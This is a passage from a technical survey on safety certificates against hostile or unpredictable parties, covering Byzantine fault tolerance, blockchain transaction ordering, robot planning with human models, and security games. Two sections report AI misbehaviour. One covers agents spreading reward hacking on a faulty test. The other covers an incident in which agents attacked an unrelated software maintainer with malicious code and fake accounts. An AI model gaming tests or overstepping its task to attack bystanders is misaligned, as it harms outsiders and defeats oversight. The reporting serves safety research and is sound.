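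This bound limits how many programs are hostile instead of what each can do. It suits open networks, where nobody can list every way a stranger's software might misbehave, but it requires all the other computers to follow the protocol exactly. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues relaxed this requirement in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005). In their model, Byzantine nodes may do anything, altruistic nodes follow the protocol, and rational nodes depart from it when that benefits them. They built a shared backup service that tolerates a limited number of Byzantine users and any number of rational ones, by making honest participation the best choice for the rational users. Nodes that collude count as Byzantine, so a group of selfish agents that learn to coordinate can use up the whole Byzantine allowance.

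### Contracts that anyone can call

Smart contracts are programs that hold money on a blockchain, and any other program can call them. Whoever assembles the next block can choose the order of its transactions and insert new ones. Suppose an exchange contract holds $10,000 and 100 tokens and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. An agent that spends $1,000 should receive about 9.1 tokens. If an opponent spends $1,000 just before the agent does, the agent gets only 7.6 tokens, and the opponent can then sell its tokens back for a profit of about $180, ignoring fees.

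In *Clockwork Finance* (2021), Babel, Daian and colleagues treat such attacks as a maximisation problem. They define extractable value as the most a player can gain from a given state by choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. They call a new contract safe to combine with existing ones if adding it raises this maximum by no more than a chosen fraction. They modelled four widely used financial protocols and, without programming in any attack, found an average of about $56 million a month in extractable value.

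The search covers every attack on the contracts in the model, but not attacks through contracts that the designer left out. It also grows very fast with the number of transactions, since ten have 3.6 million possible orders and twenty have more than two billion billion. The agent in the example can protect itself with less computation by attaching a condition that cancels its purchase unless it receives at least 9 tokens. That minimum holds for every order of transactions, whether or not anyone has searched it.

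### Misbehaviour that spreads between agents

Experimental evidence counts against modelling other AI agents as parts that fail occasionally and independently of each other, an approach designers may prefer if they find worst-case models too pessimistic. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents working alone broke this rule 7 per cent of the time. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record held only honest work.

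These numbers matter for any design that relies on agents checking each other. Suppose four agents act one after another in a system that tolerates one failure. If each cheats 7 per cent of the time independently, two or more cheat in 2.7 per cent of cases. If the rate jumps to 94 per cent once a cheat is in the record, that rises to 19 per cent. The Byzantine threshold is still correct, but a designer who assumes independence will set the number of failures to tolerate too low.

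Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats and the record marked nearly all of them as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats copied them. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when they stayed silent.

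The agents copied what seemed to work or to be allowed, which doesn't make them opponents, and all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on the next problem. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere. A worst-case model of the whole group would cover the spread but would also assume malice that the agents didn't show. Keeping agents from seeing each other's unchecked work is less drastic and makes independence more plausible.

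### An agent that attacked a bystander

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had open internet access, and the institute had switched off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

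The maintainer had nothing to do with the challenge, and the agent had no goal involving the maintainer. The agent was trying to finish its task, and the project looked like a way in. Assuming that other programs are rational would not have protected the maintainer, because an attack that might help an agent reach its goal isn't a dominated strategy.

The institute's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the incident with simulated tools and added to the agent's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the notes also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A designer therefore can't set an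 action bound by asking another agent what it would do.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or less. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable version might have gone ahead. The newer Claude models more often suspected an alignment test, which may partly explain their restraint. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate may differ in real systems.

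Fake accounts also let an attacker get around a limit on the number of hostile parties. If a project accepts a change once three of its four reviewers approve, one hostile reviewer can't get a change accepted alone, but a program that controls three of the accounts can. The number of accounts is a usable bound only if something outside the program's control, such as an identity check, stops it from opening more.

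## Limiting the opponent to behaviour a model finds plausible

An action bound that covers everything third parties are able to do often leaves the agent few safe actions, or no safe state at all. A designer who knows something about what third parties want can try to narrow the bound with a behavioural model. The model removes the actions it rates as very unlikely, and the worst-case opponent picks the most harmful of those that remain. This gives the agent more freedom if the model is good, but a bad model may remove the action that causes a failure, so the agent also has to keep checking the model's fit as it runs.

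### From goals to an action bound

Most of this work assumes bounded rationality, meaning that people pursue their goals with limited skill, information or effort. The model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is the rationality parameter and the reward measures how well the action serves the person's goal. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action gets nearly all the probability.

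Suppose the shop with momentum faces only one third party, a supplier that sells more when the shop grows. Each day the supplier chooses a push *d* of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 on the shop's rate of change, for example by tightening or relaxing its credit terms. The designer uses *d* as the reward and discards any push with a probability below 5 per cent. The agent can still push with a strength of 6. The table gives the reserve the shop needs when it is losing $1,000 a day, in units of $100.

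| β | Probability of *d* = −2 | Worst push that remains | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −2 | 12.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.7% | −1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 0.03% | +1 | 7.1 |

At β = 0 the model rules out no behaviour, so the reserve is the same as in the full worst case. At β = 2 the certificate depends on the supplier's help.

The designer still has to choose β. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed estimating it from behaviour and interpreting it as confidence in the model, not as a fact about the person. In the paper's example, a small quadcopter predicts that a woman will walk straight to her goal, but she steps around spilt coffee that is missing from the robot's model. Her detour is sensible, but the model gives it a low probability, so the robot lowers its estimate of β and its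 forecast of her position spreads over more of the room. The planner kept the probability of a collision below 1 per cent without treating the woman as an opponent.

### The roundabout experiments

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to the worst-case game. In the paper, a robot car merges into a roundabout or changes lanes on a highway near a human-driven car.

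The robot starts with a list of paths the driver might take over the next two seconds. It scores each path for speed, comfort, progress, staying on course and avoiding collisions, using weights learned from recorded traffic. The score also depends on the driver's role. A follower responds to the robot's plan, while a leader chooses a path expecting the robot to respond.

The role and β are unknown, so the robot considers both roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20), and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination from what the driver has just done. It then averages the forecasts, weighted by these probabilities, and discards every path whose probability is 0.001 or less. The highest and lowest acceleration and turning rate in the remaining paths become the action bound. The robot solves the usual Hamilton-Jacobi game with this bound, or in practice looks up a solution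 computed in advance. A safety controller overrides the robot's planner whenever the other car reaches the edge of the unsafe set.

If the driver fits neither role, the belief moves to the lowest β. All paths then look about equally likely, and the bound grows back towards the full range. This works only if the threshold is low enough. With *N* equally likely paths, each has probability 1/*N*, so a threshold of 0.001 would discard every path on a list of 1,000 or more.

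Tian and colleagues simulated 20 interactions for each combination of scenario and driver type. Modelled drivers played the leader-follower game rationally, noisy drivers played it imperfectly, and unmodelled drivers held their controls constant, as a distracted person might. The table gives the average number of time steps per run in which the safety controller took over.

| Scenario and driver | Full worst case | Restricted bound |
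|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout, unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Highway, modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Highway, unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 |

With modelled drivers at the roundabout, overrides fell by about 80 per cent and the robot's reward rose by 28 per cent. Hardly anything changed with unmodelled drivers, as intended, because the robot should then fall back on the full worst case. No run with either method ended in a collision, though 20 runs without one are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent.

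Two further tests removed parts of the method. In the first, the robot did not infer β and trusted the leader-follower model completely. The table gives a collision rate of 25 for unmodelled drivers. The text treats this as a percentage, which would mean five crashes if this test also had 20 runs. In the second, the robot inferred β but assumed that drivers ignore the robot. Modelled drivers were responding to it, and the simpler model could account for their responses only as noise. The robot's confidence in the model stayed low, and overrides were back at 24.7. A shop could similarly treat ordinary bargain-hunters as unpredictable if its model of customers left out their reactions to its prices.

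The last experiment replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of cars and treated one car in each pair as the robot. The restricted bound gave smaller unsafe sets than the full worst case and flagged fewer interactions as unsafe. Human drivers still entered these smaller sets often enough for Tian and colleagues to conclude that their method remains more cautious than people. The recordings came from the same collection as the data used for the reward weights, which may have made the model look better than it would on other roads. A replayed driver also can't react to the robot or try to mislead it.

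### What the proof still covers

The proof for the restricted game shows that the robot stays safe if every action the driver takes is within the restricted bound. It doesn't cover the discarded actions, and nothing like the shop's refund rule prevents a third party from taking them.

Discarded actions can be fairly common even when the model is exactly right. At β = 1, the supplier picks −2 or −1 on 4.3 per cent of days, so the chance of at least one such day in 30 is about 74 per cent. Most of these days do no harm because the shop is not at the edge of its safe set, but the certificate doesn't cover them.

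A threshold for single paths also does not limit the total probability of the paths it removes. If 500 paths each had a probability of 0.0009, a threshold of 0.001 would discard all of them, although the driver would take one of them 45 per cent of the time. A designer who wants to control the risk should instead limit the total probability discarded.

### How long trust lasts

An opponent who understands the method can behave well until the bound shrinks, and then attack. Suppose the shop's agent starts with even odds that the supplier wants the shop to grow (β = 1) or might do anything (β = 0). The supplier pushes +2 every day for 30 days, and each day multiplies the odds in favour of β = 1 by about 3.2. The agent uses the freedom that the shrinking bound gives it. On day 30 the shop is losing $1,000 a day and has 8.3 units above its floor, the least the certificate allows.

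The supplier now switches to −2. Each hostile day divides the odds by about 17, so the model assigns −2 a probability above 5 per cent, and restores the full bound, only after 12 such days. The shop falls below its floor a little more than one day after the switch.

Forgetting old evidence speeds this up. In 2018 Fisac and colleagues let the robot's belief drift slightly back towards an even split between observations, since a model that fits now may not fit later. If the shop's belief moves 1 per cent of the way each day, the full bound returns after two hostile days instead of 12, which is still too late. Even an instant warning would not have saved the shop. Widening the bound would have shown that the agent's reserve was too small without refilling it, and at the edge of its safe set the agent was already acting as strongly as it could.

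*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) works out how slow such learning can be. It treats the learning algorithm as a dynamical system, with the robot's current estimate as the state and the person's actions as the controls. The same mathematics that finds unsafe states then gives the longest time a person could keep the robot from becoming, say, 90 per cent sure of their goal.

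They used the worst-case learning time to plan a robot car's left turn in front of an oncoming car that might go straight or turn. The robot guarded against both possibilities at first and committed to one later. When it started with the wrong belief and committed after a third of a second, a time chosen by rule of thumb, the smallest gap between the cars averaged −1.55 metres, meaning they overlapped. When it waited for the worst-case learning time, the gap averaged 0.54 metres. The robot also finished closer to its goal than one that guarded against both possibilities throughout.

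This calculation works only if the person's true goal shows in their behaviour. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore limit the deceptive driver to actions that are reasonably likely for someone with that goal, because a driver who means to turn must turn eventually. A supplier planning to harm the shop can act exactly like a friendly one until the day of the attack, in which case no finite learning time exists.

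### A game over beliefs

The method of Tian and colleagues has another weakness, even without a sudden betrayal. When the robot computes its unsafe set, it assumes that the current bound will hold for the next two seconds, although it may learn something in that time that changes the bound. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the robot's learning part of the game. The state *z* contains the physical state *x* and the robot's belief *b*, and every action the opponent takes changes both.

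In their main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Each type has its own set of possible movements, and the Segway rider can cross the road at up to 8 metres per second, compared with 2 for the pedestrian. The action bound *D*(*z*) combines the sets of all types to which the robot gives at least a threshold probability. In the notation used for the shop, the reach-avoid equation becomes

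*V*(*z*) = min { *g*(*x*), max { *ℓ*(*x*), max over *u* of [ min over *d* in *D*(*z*) of *V*(*F*(*z*, *u*, *d*)) ] } }

where *F* gives the next physical state and the next belief. The full version also lets the opponent choose the disturbances and the measurement errors.

The opponent can now act ambiguously to exploit the robot's uncertainty later, and the robot's policy takes this into account. The robot can also act to learn the opponent's type. In one simulated run, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider. The car steered left, the person's response showed that they were a pedestrian, and the car passed safely on the other side. No type is ruled out permanently, because an excluded type re-enters the bound as soon as its probability recovers.

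The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. Whatever the opponent does next, the robot must already assign at least the threshold probability to some opponent type that could do it. With a threshold of zero, the hypothesis always holds and the game is the full worst-case game.

On a five-variable version, small enough to solve accurately on a grid, the belief game had no failures in 1,000 trials against opponents who satisfied the hypothesis. It took 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 for the full worst case. Against opponents who could also act like types the robot had discarded, it failed in 3.3 per cent of trials, while the full worst case still had no failures.

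The full example has 18 variables, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks instead. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 trials that failed and, in brackets, the percentage that either failed or ran out of time.

| Simulated person | Robot trusts the likeliest type | Full worst case | Belief game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary within the inferred bound | 40.7 (40.7) | 22.3 (84.6) | 5.7 (5.9) |
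| Same adversary, free to leave the bound | 62.5 (62.5) | 8.1 (84.4) | 36.4 (36.4) |
| Walks to a goal with some noise | 10.3 (10.3) | 5.2 (54.5) | 0.5 (0.7) |

The belief game does much better than the full worst case when its assumption holds, but much worse when an adversary breaks it. Even the worst-case policy fails against such an adversary, because it is only a learned approximation. It also rarely finishes the crossing, so a designer can't simply choose it over the belief game.

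The inference hypothesis is more plausible for a pedestrian near a highway than for the shop's supplier. A person has to walk towards the middle of the highway before reaching it, which gives the robot time to change its belief. The supplier can switch from +2 to −2 without warning. The belief game would assume that the supplier can't push −2 until the agent considers that plausible, so it would leave out the sudden attack that emptied the shop's reserve.

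Limiting the opponent in this way also affects which deceptions it learns. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) reports that the trained adversary in the 18-variable example moves to keep the robot's belief close to an even split. This makes sense inside the game, because the adversary loses actions whenever the robot becomes confident. A real attacker keeps all its actions whatever the robot believes, and may do better by making the robot confident in a false belief.

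### Certifying the inference as well

The same work simulated 20,000 encounters with one trained adversary. The adversary left the inferred bound in 475 of them, and 338 of those (71 per cent) ended in a safety failure. When the adversary stayed within the bound, 100 encounters ended in a safety failure, or about one in 200.

Hu therefore trains a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the inference will hold. If the classifier predicts that it won't, the system hands control to a person or switches to a more cautious filter. The classifier excludes nearly 5 per cent of starting situations. In 20,000 new simulations from the rest, safety failures fell from 438 to 107, and the certified probability of safety rose from 97.3 to 99.2 per cent. The inference had failed in 101 of the 107 cases.

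Hu points out that these percentages apply to encounters with that one adversary, not to every permitted opponent. Hu expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures, which is reasonable for ordinary pedestrians but less so for an attacker who could search many starting situations for the few that the classifier wrongly trusts. The certificate also assumes that the robot's interventions don't change how encounters unfold, which would be false if people adapted to the robot.

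### Counting on people to give way

People often change their plans because of what a robot does, and a robot can finish sooner if it plans for this. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) simulates a robot arm and a human arm reaching for mugs and bottles on the same table. Its method, SLIDE, predicts the person's movements from the robot's own plan and uses the prediction to bound the person's actions. If the robot goes for a bottle, the model predicts that the person will choose a mug. The rest of the method is a belief game like the one in *Deception Game*.

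On average, the bound covered about 40 per cent of the person's physical range of control, compared with just over 60 per cent when the prediction ignored the robot's plan. This difference almost disappeared when the person was changing goals, so the prediction narrowed the bound least when the robot was influencing the person.

SLIDE reached an object in 1.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 seconds for a full worst-case policy. Collisions occurred in 1.9 per cent of 1,000 trials with SLIDE and 1.4 per cent with the worst-case policy, a difference that chance could explain. The worst-case policy completed 97 per cent of its trials, so in this task the narrower bound saved some time but was not needed to make the robot useful.

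Pandya and colleagues also tested the robot with kinds of people who were not in the model's training data. With stubborn people, who never changed their goal, the collision rate stayed at 1.8 per cent. With people who always went for the object they thought the robot wanted, it rose to 3.8 per cent. These people followed a fixed rule and did not search for the robot's weaknesses, so an opponent that did might do more damage. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case policy when predictions turn out badly, but the robot would again have to detect this in time.

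*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) gives a faster way to solve the restricted game. The opponent is a human interacting with a robot, and may choose any sequence of actions whose squared distance from the robot's prediction is at most λ, a margin the designer sets. At λ = 0 the robot plans for exactly the predicted actions, and with no limit on λ it plans for the full worst case. The method first solves a simplified game whose solution has an exact formula, then improves the answer by random search. An inner loop searches for more harmful human actions, and an outer loop searches for better robot responses.

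The random search is fast enough to run while the robot moves, whereas solving the driving example exactly took more than an hour. In a test, 24 people built a Lego tower while a drone circled the room. The drone came within half a metre of them less often than under an older approximate method, and they rated it as safer. But the search stops after a limited time and can miss the worst action within the margin, so the result is not a certificate. The margin is also fixed in advance, and the method doesn't check whether the person still behaves as predicted.

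### Software and market opponents

All these experiments involve cars, pedestrians, robot arms or drones. Hu and colleagues suggest extending their game to detect manipulative behaviour by generative AI. ReGuard, the language-model guardrail that Pandya and Bajcsy later worked on, looks ahead for failures, but its simulated users follow fixed rules and are not opponents.

Applying the method to software would require a reward that explains the other program's behaviour. Drivers share many goals, and recorded traffic shows how they trade them off. An unfamiliar program's goals may be secret, and its owner can replace it overnight, so a long record of good behaviour may describe software that is no longer running. Even knowing the goal may not help much. The agent that attacked a software maintainer during the UK AI Security Institute's test was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and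 a model based on that goal could easily have assigned a negligible probability to an attack on a bystander.

A market price results from many traders' decisions, so there is no single reward to put into exp(β × reward). The volatility band used in superhedging is a closer match, but it has no β from which the trader could tell that the band has become too narrow. A price can also jump without any smaller movement beforehand.

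A designer can sometimes create the early signs that software lacks. A notice period, like the one suggested for large returns, would reveal the supplier's −2 before it took effect. New accounts could start with low limits that rise slowly, so that an attacker has to spend time and money on each account.

### Using the model only for planning

Predictions can also be useful without changing the action bound. *From Gambits to Assurances* (Hu, 2025) describes a robot whose safety filter guards against the worst human behaviour, while its planner uses predictions to avoid situations where the filter would have to intervene. If the prediction is wrong, the robot makes a clumsy last-minute manoeuvre, but the guarantee still holds. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this approach from filters whose operating conditions change with the robot's uncertainty.

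*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a similar separation for competing robots. Each robot first gets a filter designed to keep it safe whatever the opponent does, then learns to win with that filter in place. The filters are learned, so they need the same separate checks as other neural certificates, but they don't depend on a forecast of the opponent.

The shop could likewise hold 12.5 units when it is losing $1,000 a day, as the full bound requires, and use its model of the supplier only to decide when to place orders. If the supplier then turned hostile after 30 friendly days, the shop would lose some sales but could not fall below its floor. However, the shop could never spend the 4.2 units that trusting the model would have released. If the supplier's full strength were 6 instead of 2, no reserve would be large enough, and better planning could not restore the certificate.

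## Weighting or budgeting the opponent's harmful choices

A cut-off treats nearly identical actions very differently. With a threshold of 5 per cent, a certificate must cover a push with a probability of 5.1 per cent but not one at 4.9 per cent. A designer can avoid this by keeping every action in the model and making the harmful ones less likely, or by limiting how often the opponent can use them. Under most of these models, the certificate gives a weaker guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of failure, instead of ruling failure out.

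### An opponent who makes mistakes

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, modelled players who favour better actions but don't always choose the best one. In the usual version of this quantal response model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × payoff), so mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. Each player expects the others to err in the same way, and an equilibrium is a set of probabilities consistent with these expectations. As the errors shrink to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

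A safety designer often needs to model only the opponent's errors, because the agent computes its own move. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) models errors on both sides, which suits an organisation whose managers decide by judgement how much to spend on protection.

Suppose that after the agent moves, the opponent has three replies that leave safety margins of 5, 3 and −1, where a negative margin means failure. The opponent picks each reply with probability proportional to exp(−β × margin), so it favours replies that leave smaller margins. At β = 0.2 the three weights are 0.37, 0.55 and 1.22, which give probabilities of 17, 26 and 57 per cent. The average margin is +1.06, yet the opponent causes a failure more than half the time. At β = 0.5 the average margin is −0.29 and the opponent causes a failure 84 per cent of the time.

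A positive average therefore certifies nothing about avoiding failure, for the same reason as the average in the value equation for chatbots.

The designer should look at the probability of failure instead. In this model, that probability never falls as β rises, so an upper limit on β is enough to bound it. The guarantee also needs a limit on the number of encounters, because the opponent has some chance of choosing any action, including a harmful one, in each encounter. Even at β = 0, when the opponent chooses at random, the agent would survive ten encounters only 1.7 per cent of the time.

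### Two meanings of β

In the three-reply example, β measures skill at causing harm, so a low β means a weak opponent. This differs from the confidence-aware action bounds, where β measured how strongly people pursue their own goals and a low value meant an unpredictable person and a wider bound.

A designer who confuses the two definitions of β will relax when they should be more cautious. Suppose a supplier's pushes look random, so that β is close to 0 under either definition. Under the first, the supplier might do anything, and the shop losing $1,000 a day needs the full reserve of 12.5 units. Under the second, the supplier is too clumsy to do much harm on purpose, and the designer may accept a smaller reserve. The designer can't tell from the data whether the supplier is clumsy or has a goal that the designer hasn't thought of.

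The value of β also depends on the units of the margins. If the margins in the example are in hundreds of dollars, β = 0.2 becomes 0.002 when the designer switches to dollars. A value fitted in one setting is of little use in another unless the stakes are comparable.

### Counting steps of reasoning

Level-k models describe limited foresight instead of random error. A level-0 player acts at random, and each higher level responds optimally to the one just below. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, use a variant in which each player assumes the others are spread over all the lower levels. They find that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games.

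Suppose refund fraud costs a shop $300 through its website and $100 by post, and the shop can check only one channel. A level-0 fraudster picks a channel at random, so a level-1 shop checks the website, where it has more to lose. A level-2 fraudster expects this and uses the post, so a level-3 shop checks the post. A level-4 fraudster expects that and uses the website.

The level-3 shop stops every level-2 fraudster, but it loses $300 to every level-4 fraudster and to half of the level-0 ones, who don't think at all. Unlike a worst-case defence, its guarantee covers only the levels the designer has checked. If the number of steps players think follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, about 7 per cent of them think four steps or more.

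These models also require both sides to choose without seeing each other's move. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, rejected level-k reasoning for attackers who can watch the defence first, because these attackers don't need to guess the defender's move.

### The soft minimum

A designer can also let the opponent choose any probabilities but penalise it for departing from a reference, such as the recorded behaviour of ordinary customers. The penalty is usually based on relative entropy, which is the sum of *q* log(*q*/*p*) over all actions, where *p* is the reference probability of an action and *q* is the opponent's. It is zero when the opponent follows the reference and grows as the opponent's probabilities differ more from the reference.

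The opponent then minimises the average margin plus 1/β times the relative entropy. Its best choice makes *q* proportional to *p* × exp(−β × margin), which is the quantal response again when all the reference probabilities are equal. The smallest total it can reach is the soft minimum:

−(1/β) log [ sum of *p* × exp(−β × margin) ]

This expression is close to the ordinary average when β is small and to the minimum when β is large. It is smooth, which makes it convenient for training neural networks. With equal reference probabilities, it gives the following values for the three replies.

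| β | Probability of the harmful reply | Average margin | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 57% | 1.06 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 84% | −0.29 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 98% | −0.91 | 0.08 |
| 2 | More than 99.9% | −1.00 | −0.45 |

The soft minimum is larger than the average because it includes the opponent's charge. If a designer replaced the minimum over *d* in the Isaacs equation with the soft minimum and kept the test *V* ≥ 0, the test would certify this state at β = 1, even though the opponent picks the harmful reply 98 per cent of the time.

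Whatever the opponent does, the average margin is at least the soft minimum minus the relative entropy divided by β, so the guarantee weakens as the relative entropy grows. An opponent who always picks the harmful reply has a relative entropy of log 3, or about 1.10. At β = 1 the guaranteed margin is therefore 0.08 − 1.10 = −1.02, just below the true −1. Subtracting this largest possible penalty makes the soft minimum sound again, but at β = 0.2 it lowers the estimate to −3.80, which is very conservative.

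Engineers have used exponential weights of this kind for decades. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, trace the idea to Howard and Matheson (1972). They also mention "neurotic breakdown", a known problem that can occur when a controller is too averse to risk. No policy then keeps the weighted cost finite, much as no state remains safe when a worst-case opponent is too strong.

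### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. Chapman and colleagues use it to define a safe set. They measure each run by its largest violation of the safety limit, and count a starting state as safe if the controller can keep the average of this measure over the worst fraction α of runs below a chosen level.

If the three replies are equally likely and α is one half, the worst half of cases contains all of the −1 outcomes and some of the 3s, and averages +0.33. The state passes, although the agent fails a third of the time. A non-negative average does mean that the probability of failure is below α, because otherwise the worst α of cases would all be failures. This guarantee holds only if the assumed probabilities are right.

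CVaR can also describe an opponent because, as Chapman and colleagues explain, it equals the worst average that an opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. When each outcome is a whole run, this limit applies to the probability of the entire run. Suppose each day normally has a 5 per cent chance of being hostile, independently of other days, and α is also 5 per cent, so the opponent can multiply probabilities by at most 20. The opponent can make one particular day hostile for certain. But two particular days are both hostile with a probability of only 0.25 per cent, which the opponent can raise to at most 5 per cent. The model therefore all but excludes a supplier who turns hostile for a fortnight.

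Chapman and colleagues assume that each disturbance is independent of the controller's actions and of earlier disturbances. They demonstrate the method on a temperature system and a stormwater system, where the assumption is reasonable because rainfall doesn't depend on how the drains are operated. CVaR also complicates the calculation, because a plan that is best at the start may no longer be best by the same criterion halfway through. The step-by-step method behind the Isaacs equation therefore doesn't carry over directly, so they compute sets that lie inside the true ones.

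Distributionally robust safety lets the opponent choose the probabilities from a set around the designer's estimate. If the chance of a ruinous refund claim, estimated from records, is 0.1 per cent a day and the designer allows for an error of 0.2 percentage points, the guaranteed upper limit is 0.3 per cent a day. Over 30 days, that is about 8.6 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if the estimate is exactly right.

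If the opponent can choose new probabilities each day after seeing the state, this guarantee covers customers who learn, as long as their daily rate stays within the limit. It doesn't cover a customer who has decided to make the claim tomorrow unless the designer raises the limit to 100 per cent, which is the same as assuming the worst case.

### A limited number of attacks

Budget models limit the total of the opponent's harmful actions without assigning them probabilities. The limit on total price variation in option pricing was one example. Others cap the opponent's total effort or the number of times it can attack. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, and the guarantee is again that no failure occurs as long as the opponent stays within its budget.

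Such a limit can make a certificate possible where a permanent opponent would rule it out. In the shop with momentum, no reserve was large enough against an opponent of strength 7, because the agent can push back with a strength of only 6. Now suppose the opponent can push at strength 7 for a total of *B* days and has no effect on other days. If the shop is already losing $1,000 a day, attacking at once does the most harm, because each attack lowers the rate *v* until the agent reverses it.

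During the attack, *v* falls by 1 a day, and the balance falls by 10*B* + *B*²/2 units. The agent then raises *v* by 6 a day from −(10 + *B*) to zero, during which the balance falls by another (10 + *B*)²/12 units.

| Days of attack *B* | Reserve needed, in units of $100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 20.6 |
| 3 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 64.3 |
| No limit | No reserve is enough |

A shop that prepares for three days needs $4,860 above its floor, and a fourth day would leave it nearly $1,600 short. The budget must therefore be based on something each attack uses up, such as the fuel on the space station or a deposit the customer forfeits with every false claim. Boredom is not a reliable limit, because a program can keep asking for discounts indefinitely.

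### Tests against human attackers

Much of the evidence for quantal response in humans comes from security games. In these games, a defender has too few guards to cover every target and places them at random. The attacker sees the probability of a guard at each target, but not where the guards are, and chooses one target.

Yang and colleagues tested this with online workers, who chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards. For each gate, the screen showed the chance of a guard, the reward for success and the penalty for getting caught. Seven sets of payoffs and ten defences made 70 games, and 80 to 91 people played each one. Players earned or lost a cent per point and got no feedback until the end.

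Three of the defences assumed a quantal response, with parameters fitted to earlier players. On average, all three did significantly better than maximin, the full worst-case defence, in all seven sets of payoffs. In six of the seven, they also significantly beat a defence built for perfectly rational attackers, which does badly when people choose a gate other than the predicted one.

Two other defences guarded against the worst choice within a set of plausible ones. Like any method with a cut-off, they gave too little protection against choices outside it. One gate offered attackers a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, so attacks on it fell outside the plausible set under both methods, and it was guarded at most 5 per cent of the time. About 10 per cent of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time an attack succeeded.

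A certificate depends on the most damaging player, not the typical one. Maximin lost the least to that player in six of the seven sets of payoffs. The quantal-response defences had higher averages in exchange for a worse result against that player.

MATCH, a robust method that limits the defender's loss when an attacker makes a mistake, soon overtook ordinary quantal response. In response, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the expected value that the modelled attacker tries to maximise with a weighted sum of the chance of a guard, the reward and the penalty. The new model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51 of 100 sets of payoffs, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

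They then ran experiments in which 547 people played 11,102 games. The table shows how many of the 22 sets of payoffs led to one defence doing significantly better than the other.

| Players and game | New model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
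| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

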